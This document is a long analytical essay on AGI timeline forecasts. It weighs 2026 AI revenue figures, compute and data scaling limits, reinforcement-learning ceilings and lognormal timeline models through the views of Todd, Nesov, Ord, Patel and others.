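Todd estimates that leading AI companies' revenue is running at about $100 billion a year. He calculates that it grew 3x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 5.5x in the first nine months of 2026. It would reach $10 trillion in about four years at 3x a year, or in a little under three at 5.5x. He thinks AI that earned that much would probably be close to AGI, because $10 trillion is almost a tenth of the world economy. He calls the $10 trillion figure an order-of-magnitude guess.

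The starting point is sound, since *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) also puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion in July. The companies' third-quarter sales, multiplied by four, come to $108 billion, although the two have counted revenue differently.

Anthropic's figures come from its filings for a stock market listing, which Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* summarises. OpenAI is still private, so most of its figures come from reporters' unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* gives its quarterly sales, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives its operating loss. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, reprinted from The Wall Street Journal, covers October and November.

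| Figure for 2026 | Amount | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue in second quarter | $11.56 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic, revenue in third quarter | $16.96 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic, operating loss in third quarter | $567 million | Company filing |
| OpenAI, revenue in third quarter | $10 billion | Unnamed person |
| OpenAI, operating loss in third quarter | $10.9 billion | Unnamed person |
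| OpenAI, annualised revenue at end of September | Close to $50 billion | Chief financial officer, in an interview |
| OpenAI, annualised revenue at end of November | $50 billion | Unnamed people |

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which is still equivalent to 4.6x a year. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter. Revenue needs to grow only 32% a quarter to triple in a year, so until the end of September both companies were ahead of the trend that Todd extends to $10 trillion.

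OpenAI then stopped growing for two months, if the unnamed people are right. They blame the poor reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2, and one of them says November's figure was nearly 20% below the company's own outlook. Two months at one company don't show that the trend has ended, especially since Anthropic's filing covers only the period to September. But Todd's shorter route to $10 trillion assumes uninterrupted growth of 5.5x a year, and OpenAI's own target is lower. According to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), a Turkish summary of American reporting, OpenAI expects about $35 billion of revenue in 2026 and has told investors that it could triple to about $105 billion in 2027. Tripling in a year requires growth of about 20% every two months.

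Those expectations are still far above earlier ones. In 2025 a reader of Todd's article objected that Anthropic expected revenue of only $34.5 billion in 2027 and OpenAI only $100 billion to $120 billion in 2029, which seemed too low for companies about to build AGI. Todd answered that revenue would probably lag behind what AI could do, and that OpenAI might think investors wouldn't believe higher figures. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and OpenAI now hopes to reach its 2029 figure in 2027.

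The revenue race also depends on costs, and Anthropic comes close to covering its own. It spent $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that half of this went on short-term deals, which cost much more than long ones. Anthropic probably pays this extra because it is short of chips, not customers, which fits Todd's new order of limits. Its net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, but Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* attributes $94 billion of that to an accounting adjustment.

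OpenAI spends about two dollars for every dollar it earns. NTV, citing the technology site The Information, puts its cash burn at $45 billion in 2026, with another $40 billion expected in 2027. OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, enough for about three years at that rate. The money would last until the middle of Todd's window.

Both companies have promised to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion, almost all of it for compute, in agreements that run as late as 2045. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI has committed about $750 billion by the end of the decade. If its revenue is $105 billion in 2027, it would then have to grow about 1.4x a year for total revenue from 2027 to 2030 to match that commitment, with nothing left for salaries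 or other costs.

AI revenue already covers the next training run, the $10 billion one that Todd discussed in 2025, but not the runs after it. He expects another hundredfold increase in training compute to cost trillions, which would require several more years of threefold revenue growth or investors willing to pay in advance. Investors gave Anthropic $81 billion in November, in the largest public offering ever. But The Information reported that OpenAI had raised only $11 billion of the $20 billion it was seeking.

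### The research race and the other half of the job

Anthropic's filing is also relevant to the research race. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, yet Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in a year, to roughly 5,300. If AI were replacing researchers, the company might hire fewer people. For now, AI seems to make each employee more productive, and so more worth hiring. However, the headcount includes many people who don't do research.

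80,000 Hours cites Anthropic staff surveys in which employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their coding rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Faster coding speeds up only part of an engineer's job. Todd gives the example of an engineer who spends half the time on code and the rest on deciding what to build, coordinating with colleagues and understanding existing systems. If coding becomes 4x faster, the engineer gets 1.6x as much done. If it becomes 20x faster, as the AI Futures Project's trend suggests for 2028, the engineer gets only 1.9x as much done.

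That would be equivalent to nearly doubling the workforce. Since Todd thinks the workforce may need to double every one to three years, faster coding alone would delay the shortage of researchers by about that long. To prevent the shortage, AI also has to take over much of the other half of the job.

Todd's strongest case against AGI by 2030 is that AI may remain poor at long, vague tasks that depend on a lot of background knowledge, even if it becomes superhuman at well-defined ones. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check an answer quickly, as in mathematics and much of coding. Nobody can quickly check whether a company chose the right product or a scientist the right question, and training data contains few examples of people doing such work from start to finish. Most professional jobs include many long, vague tasks, so in this scenario AI would remain a tool.

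If AI could automate only the tasks that computers can check, revenue would stop growing when those ran out. Free models would catch up and push down prices, investment would fall, and progress would slow. In 2025 Todd thought this might leave companies unable to justify training runs above $10 billion. Revenue has since grown past the level needed to justify runs of that size, so under this objection, the stall would now come later and at a much higher level of spending.

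Todd replies that AI is also improving quickly at longer and messier tasks. METR found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its collection and in the other fields it measured. Models trained to reason about mathematics also improved at legal reasoning. Judging a business plan is easier than writing a good one, so AI can grade answers that no program can check. Todd has been too cautious before. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By September 2026 AI had solved nearly all of it. But a computer can check mathematical answers, so this success would be expected even if the objection is right.

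He considers deliberate regulation the other main reason that AGI might take longer. He also mentions a war over Taiwan, a need for years of real-world data, and models' inability to keep learning on the job. He thinks most of these problems look solvable, but that they could delay AGI until the late 2030s.

METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how long AI might lag on messy work. In September 2026 the best models completed three-hour tasks in coding, AI research and cybersecurity 80% of the time, and time horizons had been doubling every four months. At that rate they would reach a month of work in the second half of 2028 and a year near the end of 2029. Todd thinks a model that can handle a year of coding might manage only days or weeks of messier office work. Going from three days to a year takes between six and seven more doublings. At four months each, AI would be able to handle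 a year of messy work around the end of 2031. If the slow period made each doubling take three times as long, that would happen in 2036.

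## Vladimir Nesov on how long the slow period would last

Todd allows for a long future without AGI but doesn't say how long it might be. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, estimated its length in *Slowdown After 2028*. He calculated that if companies stopped raising their budgets, they would take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in training compute. He told a reader that he doesn't particularly expect this to happen but can't confidently rule it out. He gives no probability of AGI for any year.

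### The 2050 calculation

Nesov starts from the largest systems for training a single model. His figures for 2026 and 2028 are projections he made in spring 2025, and he calculates the run sizes assuming about three and a half months of training.

| Year | Chips in the system | Cost of the system | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | No figure | 2e25 |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | $4 billion to $5 billion | 3e26 |
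| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwells | $22 billion to $28 billion | 4e27 |
| 2028 | No figure | $140 billion | 5e28 |

The computing speed of these systems grows about 2,000-fold in six years, or roughly 3.55x a year. Most of the growth comes from spending, which rises 2.35x a year. The rest comes from price-performance, the amount of computing a dollar buys, which improves about 1.4x a year. If spending kept rising at that rate, a system would cost $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thinks that probably can't happen unless AI has become much more capable by then.

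If spending stays flat after 2028, compute grows only as fast as price-performance. The number of years *t* until the next 2,000-fold increase is then

*t* = ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6

which leads to about 2050. The result is sensitive to the growth rate:

| Growth per year after 2028 | Years for another 2,000-fold increase | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 42 | 2070 |
| 1.3x | 29 | 2057 |
| 1.4x | 22.6 | About 2050 |
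| 1.55x | 17 | 2045 |
| 1.6x | 16 | 2044 |

If the $140 billion systems arrive in 2029 instead, each date moves a year later.

These dates are for raw compute. If algorithms also become 3x more efficient each year, the rate 80,000 Hours uses, effective compute grows by about 6.2 OOMs from 2022 to 2028. If algorithms keep improving at that rate while compute grows 1.4x a year, the next 6.2 OOMs take ten years, until 2038. If algorithmic progress falls to 1.5x a year, the same growth takes 19 years, until 2047. So Nesov's calculation supports a wait of two decades only if algorithms slow down as well. One reader guessed, with low confidence, that the rate of algorithmic progress would halve within two or three years if companies stopped adding compute and staff.

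### Whether chips will keep getting cheaper

Much of the discussion under the post is about the 1.4x figure. One reader started from chip supply instead of budgets and calculated that compute would grow about 1.56x a year if chip production grew 1.3x a year and each chip improved 1.2x.

Nesov reached nearly the same rate by looking at what companies could afford. The largest projects of the dot-com bubble cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the largest technology companies could spend about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If AI spending recovered similarly after a crash, a training system in 2050 might cost $840 billion instead of $140 billion. Spending six times as much would bring the same gain as five years of falling chip prices, so the second 2,000-fold increase would come around 2045. Nesov expected investment to collapse in the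 early 2030s and then recover from a lower level, so growth would be much less steady than 1.55x a year suggests.

The same reader suggested that chip makers' profit margins would shrink once demand stopped rising, which would make compute cheaper. Nesov replied that avoidable margins are at most about 60% of the cost of a training system. Removing them would give a one-time 2.5x increase in the compute a company could buy, which would shorten the 22.5 years by about 2.8. If margins fell before 2029, the extra growth would come during the scale-up and make the later drop sharper. According to a later comment, Nvidia's margin is only about a quarter of the cost of a data centre, in which case removing it would save less than a year.

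Another reader asked why price-performance should keep improving at all, since better chips have required ever more research spending, and research budgets will probably level off if spending on chips does. Nesov answered that he uses the historical rate as an anchor and isn't confident it will continue. He added that improvements in chipmaking take many years to arrive, so spending in the 2020s could still produce better chips in the 2030s. A third commenter expected computing power per unit of chip area to grow 1.25x a year until 2045 and the area a dollar buys to grow 1.1x, so computing power per dollar would grow roughly 1.4x a year.

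The reader's objection is strong because it extends Aschenbrenner and Todd's reasoning about algorithms to hardware. As the reader conceded, demand for phones and other devices would still pay for some chip research. But 1.4x may well be too high while AI spending is flat, and at 1.2x the date moves to 2070.

### Money and text

A slowdown in compute would delay AGI for decades only under further conditions. Nesov names three:

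- AI doesn't become a transformative commercial success by about 2029, so funding stops growing.
- Developers run out of natural text at about the same time.
- Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks mostly draws out abilities that a model already has.

Nesov based his funding estimate on today's technology giants. A product that is mildly useful to everyone in the world earns on the order of $100 billion a year, so the winning AI companies' revenue might level off there if their models stopped improving. OpenAI and Anthropic together already earn money at about that rate. Nesov thought a company with that revenue could sustain a $200 billion project every two years. If models improve a lot, the better comparison is with the world's wages, which are in the tens of trillions of dollars. The revenue of 2026 therefore makes an early collapse in funding less likely, but it doesn't show that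 anyone could pay for a $770 billion system.

Nesov expects the shortage of text sooner than Epoch AI does because he assumes that developers use mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. An MoE model divides many of its parameters among sub-networks called experts, and a small router picks a few experts for each token. At a sparsity of 1:32, one parameter in 32 is active at a time. Using fewer parameters per token saves calculation, so a developer can train a better model with the same compute.

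The saving comes at a price in data. Each expert sees only some of the tokens, so the whole model needs more of them. Nesov cites measurements from January 2025 which found that the best number of tokens per active parameter is about 3x higher than for a dense model at 1:8 sparsity, and about 6x higher at 1:32. Meta had found about 40 tokens per parameter to be best for a large dense model, twice the 20 of the Chinchilla rule. Multiplying 40 by 6 gives 240. With *r* tokens per active parameter, a run of *C* FLOP needs

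*D* = √(*rC* / 6)

tokens, so going from 20 to 240 raises the need for data about 3.5-fold.

| Training run | Chinchilla rule (20) | MoE at 1:8 (120) | MoE at 1:32 (240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4e27 FLOP, possible in 2026 | 115 trillion | 280 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 5e28 FLOP, possible in 2028 | 410 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

Two models from 2025, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, used datasets of 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens. Repeating text up to about five times works nearly as well as adding new text, so 40 trillion tokens can be almost as useful as 200 trillion. For the 2028 run, a developer would have to repeat 100 trillion tokens 14 times, which Nesov thinks probably wouldn't work that well. The 2e29 FLOP run that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030 would need 2,800 trillion tokens at this ratio, almost four times the text that Epoch AI expected on the indexed web.

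A reader suspected that the data shortage is worse than it looks, because a huge dataset already contains a lot of redundant text. A model may learn much the same thing from each of 10,000 descriptions of different churches. Another reader replied that more text still helps with rare subjects, which may appear only once in a hundred billion tokens.

However, the limit applies only to developers who attempt such large runs. backslashN reported that most of Anthropic's frontier models of 2026 used no more than 1e26 FLOP. If that is right, each needed at most about 63 trillion tokens, even at 240 tokens per parameter, which is less than two passes through a dataset the size of Llama 4 Scout's. A shortage of text need not have limited those models, so they aren't examples of how to get around one at 5e28 FLOP.

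### Whether practice on checkable tasks creates new abilities

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers, could make up for a shortage of text. But Nesov suspected that it mostly helps a model find answers it could already find with enough tries. If so, the base model, which is the result of the initial training on text, limits how much RLVR can achieve.

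His main evidence came from a 2025 paper by Yue, Chen and colleagues, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave models *k* attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right, a measure called pass@k. Models trained with RLVR did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RLVR-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

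Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to the hardest questions it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of 25 questions, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. Nesov also noted that longer RLVR training didn't raise the number of attempts at which the base model overtook the trained one, and sometimes lowered it. An earlier experiment had made ordinary models comparable to RLVR-trained ones by training them on only 1,000 worked solutions, which suggests that they already had the ability.

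Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain how such a ceiling could arise. A common form of RLVR scores each attempt by comparing it with the others at the same problem:

*A* = (*r* − mean of *r*) / (spread of *r* + ε)

Here *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt at a problem fails, *r* equals its mean and *A* is zero for all of them, so the model learns nothing from the problem, even if it is only slightly too hard for it.

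Cai and colleagues then got past the ceiling in three rounds of training. In each round, they found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, showed it a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that the ceiling can be raised, but the new ideas came from the teacher. A company with the world's best model has no better model to use as a teacher, though it could pay human experts.

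Other researchers dispute the ceiling itself. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are right, and by that measure finds gains from RLVR at every number of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR creates new abilities by improving simple skills until a model can combine them. Suppose, for example, that a problem takes 30 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time, so it completes all 30 about once in a billion attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model could solve the whole problem about once in 24 attempts. The base model already had each skill, but nobody would have found the full solution by sampling from it.

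These experiments used small models, with at most 32 billion parameters in those by Yue and colleagues and Cai and colleagues. Nesov said in 2025 that a study of how RLVR improves with more compute could settle the matter. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues have since studied this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They start from the view that reinforcement learning unlocks new capabilities, such as long thinking and acting as an agent, though "unlocks" could describe either side's position.

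One of Nesov's readers pointed out that RLVR might be enough for progress even if it only elicits abilities the base model already has. Suppose it only teaches a model to do in one attempt what its base model does in 100. The improved model can then write training data for a new base model, which should do still better with 100 attempts, and RLVR can start again from there. It is an open question whether this cycle continues or levels off. The reader thought the cycle most plausible in mathematics and coding, where a program can remove wrong answers before they enter the training data.

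### Mathematics and ARC-AGI in 2026

The results of 2026 make a low ceiling hard to believe, at least for tasks whose answers can be checked. AI solved nearly all of FrontierMath and disproved the unit-distance conjecture, a famous problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Wiblin (2026) reports in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that the philosopher Toby Ord found the disproof impressive because it connected two areas of mathematics not previously known to be related.

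ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the third version in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%. Software features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context raised its score to 99.9% without any further training.

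This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR, because the models of 2026 also have newer base models, longer reasoning and better tools. No one outside the companies can give those base models 256 attempts at the same problems. If RLVR only elicits abilities that the base models already have, they must have far more than the low level Nesov feared in 2025. Whether or not that is so, the pessimistic reading of his third condition is now much less plausible in mathematics.

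The results are weaker evidence of general ability, because a program can check a proof and a puzzle has a definite solution. Ord pointed out that an AI learning by trial and error to run a café at a profit would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. He thinks that even within mathematics, AI hasn't shown that it can choose interesting questions or invent a new field, as Claude Shannon did with information theory, though he doesn't claim that it never will. He argues that each time AI has mastered what looked like the last difficult skill, another has turned up.

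### Toby Ord on the price of further gains

The slowdown Nesov describes begins when budgets stop growing. Ord argues that progress is already becoming more expensive, because each further improvement takes a much larger increase in compute. He told 80,000 Hours that, in the initial training on text, halving a model's remaining error takes a million times more compute.

Reinforcement learning scales even worse. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) compared two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. Letting the model think 100 times longer raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Charts for the next model, o3, show the same pattern.

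Ord then estimates how much more reinforcement learning compute would match the gain from a full GPT generation, which historically required about 100 times more training compute. Others had found that about 1,000 times more thinking gives a similar gain. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking, it would need a millionfold increase.

These increases added little to total training compute while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of it. Todd says it now makes up more than half, so multiplying it by 10 raises the total at least 5.5-fold. A millionfold increase beyond Grok 4 would require a million data centres of the size xAI used and five years of the world's electricity.

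That leaves longer thinking, which a company pays for every time someone uses the model, whereas it trains the model only once. In his essay on AI agents, as summarised in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord argues that the cost of running agents may be rising even faster than the length of the tasks they can do.

Ord's calculation is rough because it chains together several estimates and relies on a handful of charts, some without numbers on the horizontal axis. It also holds algorithms and hardware fixed. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that if algorithms become 3x more efficient each year and hardware 1.4x, effective compute grows tenfold every 1.6 years, even with a constant share of GDP going to AI. If those gains applied fully to reinforcement learning, a millionfold increase would not be impossible but would take about ten years, which is much slower than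 the growth of the past few years.

In February 2026, Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*. The following month, his *Broad Timelines* gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

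Those numbers don't match the 2030-or-later argument very well. They imply a yearly chance of about 3% until 2029, 6% from then until 2038, and 2% over the rest of the century and a little beyond. The chance eventually falls, but it is highest in the 2030s. Ord's case also depends only partly on compute. He expects the growth of chip supply to slow, and thinks that if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, building it may require new ideas. But his broad range comes just as much from disagreement among experts and from not knowing how many skills AI still lacks.

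### Doubts that don't depend on compute

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum from April 2025 predicts that on 1 January 2030 there will be no AGI and none will be imminent. Its reasons include low scores on ARC-AGI-2, simple errors in everyday use, slow progress on self-driving cars, little visible effect on productivity, and a need for fundamental discoveries that could take decades. None of them is a limit on compute. The author grants that training compute has probably been growing faster than Moore's law, but argues that intelligence hasn't kept up.

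These reasons give no grounds for expecting a turning point around 2030. If they are right, AGI would be about as unlikely in 2029 as in 2031, whatever happened to budgets and chip factories. The post therefore agrees with the "much later" half of the 2030-or-later argument but rejects the reason for it.

Some of its evidence is now out of date. In early 2025 the best models scored less than 5% on ARC-AGI-2, which the author took as a sign that they lacked the general intelligence to solve simple puzzles. GPT-6 Astra's score on the benchmark's successor removes much of that support. But the author also said in advance that even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-2 wouldn't show that a system is AGI, so the prediction could still be right.

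A later post on the forum puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand. It does use compute, citing Ord's figure of a million data centres as proof that companies can't keep scaling up reinforcement learning, but its main argument is that AI learns slowly. AlphaStar, a program that plays the game StarCraft II, practised for the equivalent of 60,000 years, over 2,500 times the post's generous estimate for a human professional. The author doubts that any amount of scaling will close such a gap. The post also claimed that no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any academic field, which the disproof of Erdős's conjecture now contradicts. The gap in learning speed is harder to dismiss, since a model can prove a new theorem and still need far more practice than a person to learn a new job.

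## Dwarkesh Patel and lab researchers on the falling yearly chance of AGI

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, also regards slow learning as the main obstacle to AGI. Most of his essay of 2 June 2025, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, is about how AI models don't get better at a job with practice. He compares using one to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom plays once, makes a mistake and leaves, so the next has only written notes to learn from. The argument that AGI comes by about 2030 or much later appears in the last few lines and depends on a different obstacle, the supply of compute.

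### From growing compute to a falling chance

At the end of his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel calls AGI timelines "very lognormal" and repeats Aschenbrenner's slogan, "this decade or bust". He then explains that by "bust" he means a lower yearly probability, which he admits is less catchy.

He reasons that companies drove the past decade's progress by raising the training compute of their best models more than fourfold a year. They can't keep doing this beyond this decade because of limits on chips, power and even the share of GDP they can spend. Progress will then have to come mostly from algorithms. But researchers will already have found the easier improvements, "at least under the deep learning paradigm", so the yearly chance of AGI "craters".

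Patel doesn't say how far the yearly chance would fall. On 80,000 Hours' growth rates, slower compute growth alone would lower it by about two-fifths, and slower algorithmic progress would bring the total fall to two-thirds. The steep fall Patel predicts therefore depends on his claim about algorithms, which he makes in one sentence. He also limits that claim to deep learning. A new approach to AI would probably come with easy improvements of its own, so the yearly chance could fall less if one emerged.

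### What a lognormal curve implies

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. On an ordinary scale, a lognormal curve rises quickly, peaks early and has a long tail. If the median wait for AGI is 7 years, a wait of less than 3.5 years is as likely as one of more than 14. The probability that AGI arrives within *t* years is

Φ(ln(*t* / *m*) / σ)

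where *m* is the median wait, σ sets the width of the curve, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point.

Patel gives even odds that AI will learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, seven years after he wrote the essay. The essay has no median for AGI itself, so the next table uses seven years as the median wait, with an illustrative σ of 1. This puts about two-thirds of the probability between 2.6 and 19 years.

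| Twelve months starting in | Probability, as seen from mid-2025 | Yearly chance, if it has not happened before |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | 9.3% | 10.4% |
| Mid-2029 | 8.0% | 11.3% |
| Mid-2030 | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Mid-2032 | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Mid-2035 | 3.5% | 9.7% |
| Mid-2045 | 1.1% | 7.4% |

Seen from 2025, the probability that AGI arrives in a given year falls steadily after an early peak. Much of that fall occurs because AGI may already have arrived, not because progress slows. The chance that it has arrived by mid-2035 is 64%, which leaves less probability for later years. The yearly chance barely changes around 2030. Even if σ is 2 instead of 1, it falls only from 7.1% to 6.4% between the 2029 and 2030 rows.

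A lognormal curve therefore gives no reason to expect a sharp drop around 2030. The drop has to come from the claim that compute growth will slow. If the amount of compute AGI needs is lognormal, it follows a bell curve when measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs). If effective compute then grows 12x a year until the end of 2030 and 2.25x a year afterwards, the yearly chance of AGI falls to about a third of its previous level when growth slows. That creates a step in the distribution of dates, which is no longer lognormal. Patel may have meant only that the curve has an early peak and a long tail, which is true of both curves.

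### Even odds in 2032

Patel's date for on-the-job learning falls two years after the scale-up ends. This fits a sharp drop in the yearly chance only if he also gives such learning a high chance of arriving this decade. Suppose the yearly chance of its arrival is constant until the end of 2030 and then drops to a third of that level. For the cumulative chance to reach 50% by the end of 2032, the yearly chance has to be about 11% before the drop and under 4% after it, which puts the cumulative chance at 46% by the end of 2030.

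That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, in which Patel doubts that AI will learn this way "within the next few years". If the yearly chance were 2% until mid-2028, it would have to jump to about 18% for the next two and a half years and then fall to 6%. Patel doesn't explain why the chance would jump just before compute growth ends.

Patel chose 2032 mainly because of continual learning, meaning learning that carries on while a model is in use, and his reasoning has little to do with compute. He sees no obvious way to add continual learning to present models, but he thinks researchers could find one in seven years, since GPT-1 had only just come out seven years before he wrote. If the obstacle is a missing idea, slower compute growth matters only as far as researchers need more compute to find the idea or make it work.

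Patel's other forecast is for 2028, during the scale-up. He gives even odds that by then AI will be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He compares AI's ability to use computers in 2025 to GPT-2's ability to use language, and it took four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If both of his dates are too early, he thinks the world could stay relatively normal into the 2030s or even 2040s.

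### Replies from Kokotajlo and Greenblatt

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. He replied that he largely agreed with Patel and that they seriously disagreed only about continual learning, which he gave even odds of arriving by the end of 2028. He expected AI to surpass the best human programmers in early 2028 and then speed up algorithmic research, so that advances that had seemed likely in 2032 would arrive later in 2028.

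Greenblatt also expected things to "go crazy" around 2032 but disputed that models lack a human way of learning. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. AI is worse than people at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt, but both abilities are improving. Greenblatt expects companies to fully automate AI research before AI can learn from as few examples as the best people do.

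Greenblatt also thought that something other than on-the-job learning was holding AI back in most useful work. In June 2025, AI couldn't match a human software engineer given three hours for a task, which Greenblatt blamed on poor planning and general confusion. By September 2026, the best models completed three-hour tasks in METR's tests 80% of the time. This supports his view that models could improve a great deal without learning on the job, although METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs.

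In their replies, neither Kokotajlo nor Greenblatt challenges the claim that the yearly chance falls after 2030. But if Kokotajlo is right, AI research speeds up before compute growth ends, and the slow period never arrives. If Greenblatt is right that the gap in learning is a matter of degree, more compute should help close it, so the end of the scale-up would matter more than it does in most of Patel's essay.

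### What Patel changed in December 2025

Six months later Patel published *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, which doesn't predict a sharp fall in the yearly chance of AGI in 2030 or give a deadline for compute growth. He defines AGI as AI that could completely automate, say, 95% of knowledge work jobs, and he expects it "in the next decade or two". He thinks human-level continual learning may take another 5 to 10 years. By 2030 he expects AI companies to have made significant progress on it and to earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but not to have automated all knowledge work.

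He now had stronger doubts about reinforcement learning. Companies were paying experts to build practice tasks for one skill after another, such as using a web browser or making a financial model in Excel. He argued that this work would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on the job, and that if they weren't, AGI was not close. He also cited Ord's estimate that a gain as large as the one between GPT generations would take a million times more reinforcement learning.

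In the essay, Patel also responds to the kind of forecast Kokotajlo had made. He found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to give AI that ability, when people had worked on the problem for most of a century. Greenblatt's point applies here too, since a program might do useful research by methods that differ from a child's.

Patel had said the yearly chance of AGI would be low in the 2030s and 2040s, but his later dates put much of the probability in those decades. He hasn't given the numbers needed to tell whether the yearly chance still falls after 2030. The Limitless Podcast's summary of another interview, which it doesn't date, says he suggested a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. Counting from December 2025, the yearly chance would then fall after 2030 only if he gave AGI more than about a 26% chance of arriving by the end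 of 2030.

Some of his evidence has since weakened. In December 2025 he wrote that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude below the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn, and took this as a sign of how much the models lacked. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $100 billion, which is between two and three orders of magnitude below that total. AI may still lack something important, but its commercial usefulness has grown faster than he suggested.

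### The long-timeline version

In an interview with two Anthropic researchers the month before his June essay, Patel credited the idea of a falling yearly chance of AGI to Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had worked on forecasts at Epoch AI. By then they had co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Patel has invested in it.

Erdil told Patel in April 2025 that AI able to do everything a remote worker does would arrive around 2045. Besiroglu expected it about five years sooner. He said training compute had grown by 9 or 10 orders of magnitude in ten years, and that AI had gained a major ability, such as sophisticated language or abstract reasoning, about once every 3 orders of magnitude. He thought only 3 or 4 more orders of magnitude might remain before data centres, power and chip factories took a sizeable share of world output.

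At that rate, the rest of the scale-up would bring only one more major ability. Besiroglu named three that might be missing: staying coherent over long tasks, acting independently, and understanding images, sound and text together as people do. If each took 3 OOMs, AGI would need 9. The 5 or 6 left after the scale-up would take about 30 years at 1.5x a year, putting AGI later than either man predicted. They presumably expect better algorithms to shorten the wait, or AGI to require fewer new abilities.

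Patel objected that reasoning had seemed hard too, yet companies had added it with perhaps 1% more compute. Besiroglu answered that adding reasoning looks easy only because of the hardware, data and large models that came first, and that it would have been nearly impossible in 2015. The rate of one ability per three orders of magnitude of compute is very rough, because it depends on which abilities count as major.

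Erdil added support for the step in Patel's essay that most needed it, the claim that algorithmic progress will slow along with growth in compute. He thinks much past progress in software came more from having extra chips for experiments than from human thought.

Erdil also said that reasoning models had never made an interesting connection between different fields, despite knowing so much. The 2026 disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which joined two areas of mathematics, has since provided a counterexample. Erdil's argument about compute doesn't depend on this claim, but there is now less reason to think that models still lack many abilities.

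### Five current and former lab researchers

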